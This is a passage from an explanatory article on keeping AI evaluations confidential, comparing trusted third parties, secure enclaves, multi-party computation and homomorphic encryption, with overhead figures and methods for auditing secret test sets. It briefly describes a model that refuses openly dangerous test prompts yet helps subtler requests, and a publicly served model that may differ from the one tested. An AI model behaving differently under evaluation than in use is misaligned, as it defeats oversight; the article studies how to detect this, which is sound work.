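| The test's owner runs a copy of the model | The test's owner, to run the test correctly and, if the model is secret, not to leak it |
| A third party receives both, as in NIST's AITE programme | The third party |
| Both secrets go into an enclave | The chip maker, the cloud operator and the code |
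| The two owners compute the result together in encrypted form | The mathematics, and in the fastest versions also both owners' willingness to follow the procedure |

The last arrangement is secure multi-party computation. In its simplest form, each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking shares. Suppose the hospital's number is 7 and the company's is 5, and both sides count only up to 99 and then start again at 0. The hospital splits 7 into 52 and 55, since 52 + 55 = 107, which counts as 7. The company splits 5 into 31 and 74. Each side keeps one of its shares and sends the other across, which reveals nothing because a single share is a random number. One side ends up with 52 and 31, and the other with 55 and 74.

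To add the secrets, each side adds the two shares it holds. The results are 83 and 129, which counts as 29. Together they make 112, which counts as 12, the correct sum. Multiplication is harder. If the hospital's number is x₁ + x₂ and the company's is y₁ + y₂, the product is

x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂.

The two middle terms combine shares from different sides, so the sides have to exchange further messages to calculate them without revealing the shares. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, and programs can send the messages in batches but still have to send them.

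Rajore and colleagues measured the overhead on four models with a system called EzPC. In the table, "plain" refers to the run at a trusted third party.

| Model and number of test items | Plain run, seconds per item | Enclave, seconds per item | EzPC, seconds per item | EzPC, total data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (language), 1,821 | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 | 1,442 GB |
| Airavata (Hindi language), 5,010 | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 | 75,711 GB |
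| Llama 2 7B (language), 5,153 | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 | 198,997 GB |
| VGG16 (images), 10,000 | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 | 3,167 GB |

The whole test of Llama 2 takes about four and a half minutes in a plain run, three seconds longer in an enclave, and 17.6 hours with EzPC. Rajore and colleagues call the overhead of EzPC "tractable", which is fair for the computing time, but the two computers in their experiment were connected at 24 gigabits per second. At one gigabit per second, exchanging the 198,997 gigabytes could take up to 18 days.

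The test for Llama 2 also requires only the last word of a passage, while the Gemini pilot required full answers. If every new token took 12 seconds, a 300-token answer would take an hour. Reusing earlier calculations could shorten this, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would still be far more demanding than the models in the table.

Multi-party computation also reveals the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), because both sides need to know which calculations to perform. An enclave can hide both the architecture and the parameters. The fastest multi-party systems rely on both sides following the procedure faithfully, but stronger versions do not.

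Homomorphic encryption requires much less communication. The hospital encrypts a scan and sends it to the company, whose program calculates with the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted verdict that only the hospital can open. In some simple schemes, for instance, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

E(a) × E(b) = E(a + b).

More powerful schemes allow both addition and multiplication, which is enough to approximate a neural network. But each step on encrypted numbers takes far more computation than the same step on ordinary ones. The hospital also can't tell from the encrypted verdict whether the company used the model it had entered or a better one.

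OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists both techniques among those that have promised this kind of collaboration for decades but have proved difficult to turn into practical infrastructure. Multi-party computation is already a realistic way to avoid trusting a chip maker when running a small model on a few hundred scans, but an enclave is currently more practical for a large language model.

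### A secret test can still be a bad one

All these methods can keep a test secret, but none of them checks whether the questions are good. FrontierMath's problems were mostly secret, yet many were faulty.

Rajore and colleagues propose that an auditor check a random sample of the test items. If a share *g* of the test items is sound, the probability that all κ items in the sample are sound is about g^κ. A test set with at least 5 per cent bad items would therefore have at most about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of passing a check of 100 items.

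The audit sample has to be fairly large. If 10.4 per cent of cases had major labelling errors, as in the brain tumour challenge, an auditor who checked 20 cases would have an 11 per cent chance of finding none. With 100 cases, the chance would fall to about one in 60,000. But if the audit allowed no errors, a test set with only 1 per cent bad items would fail a 100-item check 63 per cent of the time, so an organiser should probably accept a few. In the liver contest, 100 items would also be a third of all the test scans, and the hospital would have to let an outside radiologist see them.

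A dishonest owner could show the auditor a good test set and then use a different one. To prevent this, the owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to each item, which hides the item and prevents anyone from changing it later. The auditor then chooses which items to inspect, and the owner reveals only those. An enclave can later check that the items used in the test match the commitments. With multi-party computation, the owner would need a zero-knowledge proof to show that they match.

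Checking items one by one can't reveal what is missing from a test. Even if every label in the liver contest were right, the result could be useless for a hospital with different scanners. In the Gemini pilot, a model might refuse every openly dangerous request in the reserve set and still help someone who asks more subtly. Outsiders can't judge whether the test has this gap because the prompts and answers are unpublished. Few insiders can either, because MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within the working groups that defined the hazards.

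Testing a model in an enclave also doesn't ensure that the public uses the same model, a problem NIST's tests share. The enclave can record a hash of the model's parameters, but customers who use the model over the internet can't see its parameters to check them against the hash. As with NIST's sample images, an evaluator could send the same harmless prompts to the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. Language models often generate text partly at random, so the evaluator would have to turn off the randomness or compare many answers to each prompt.
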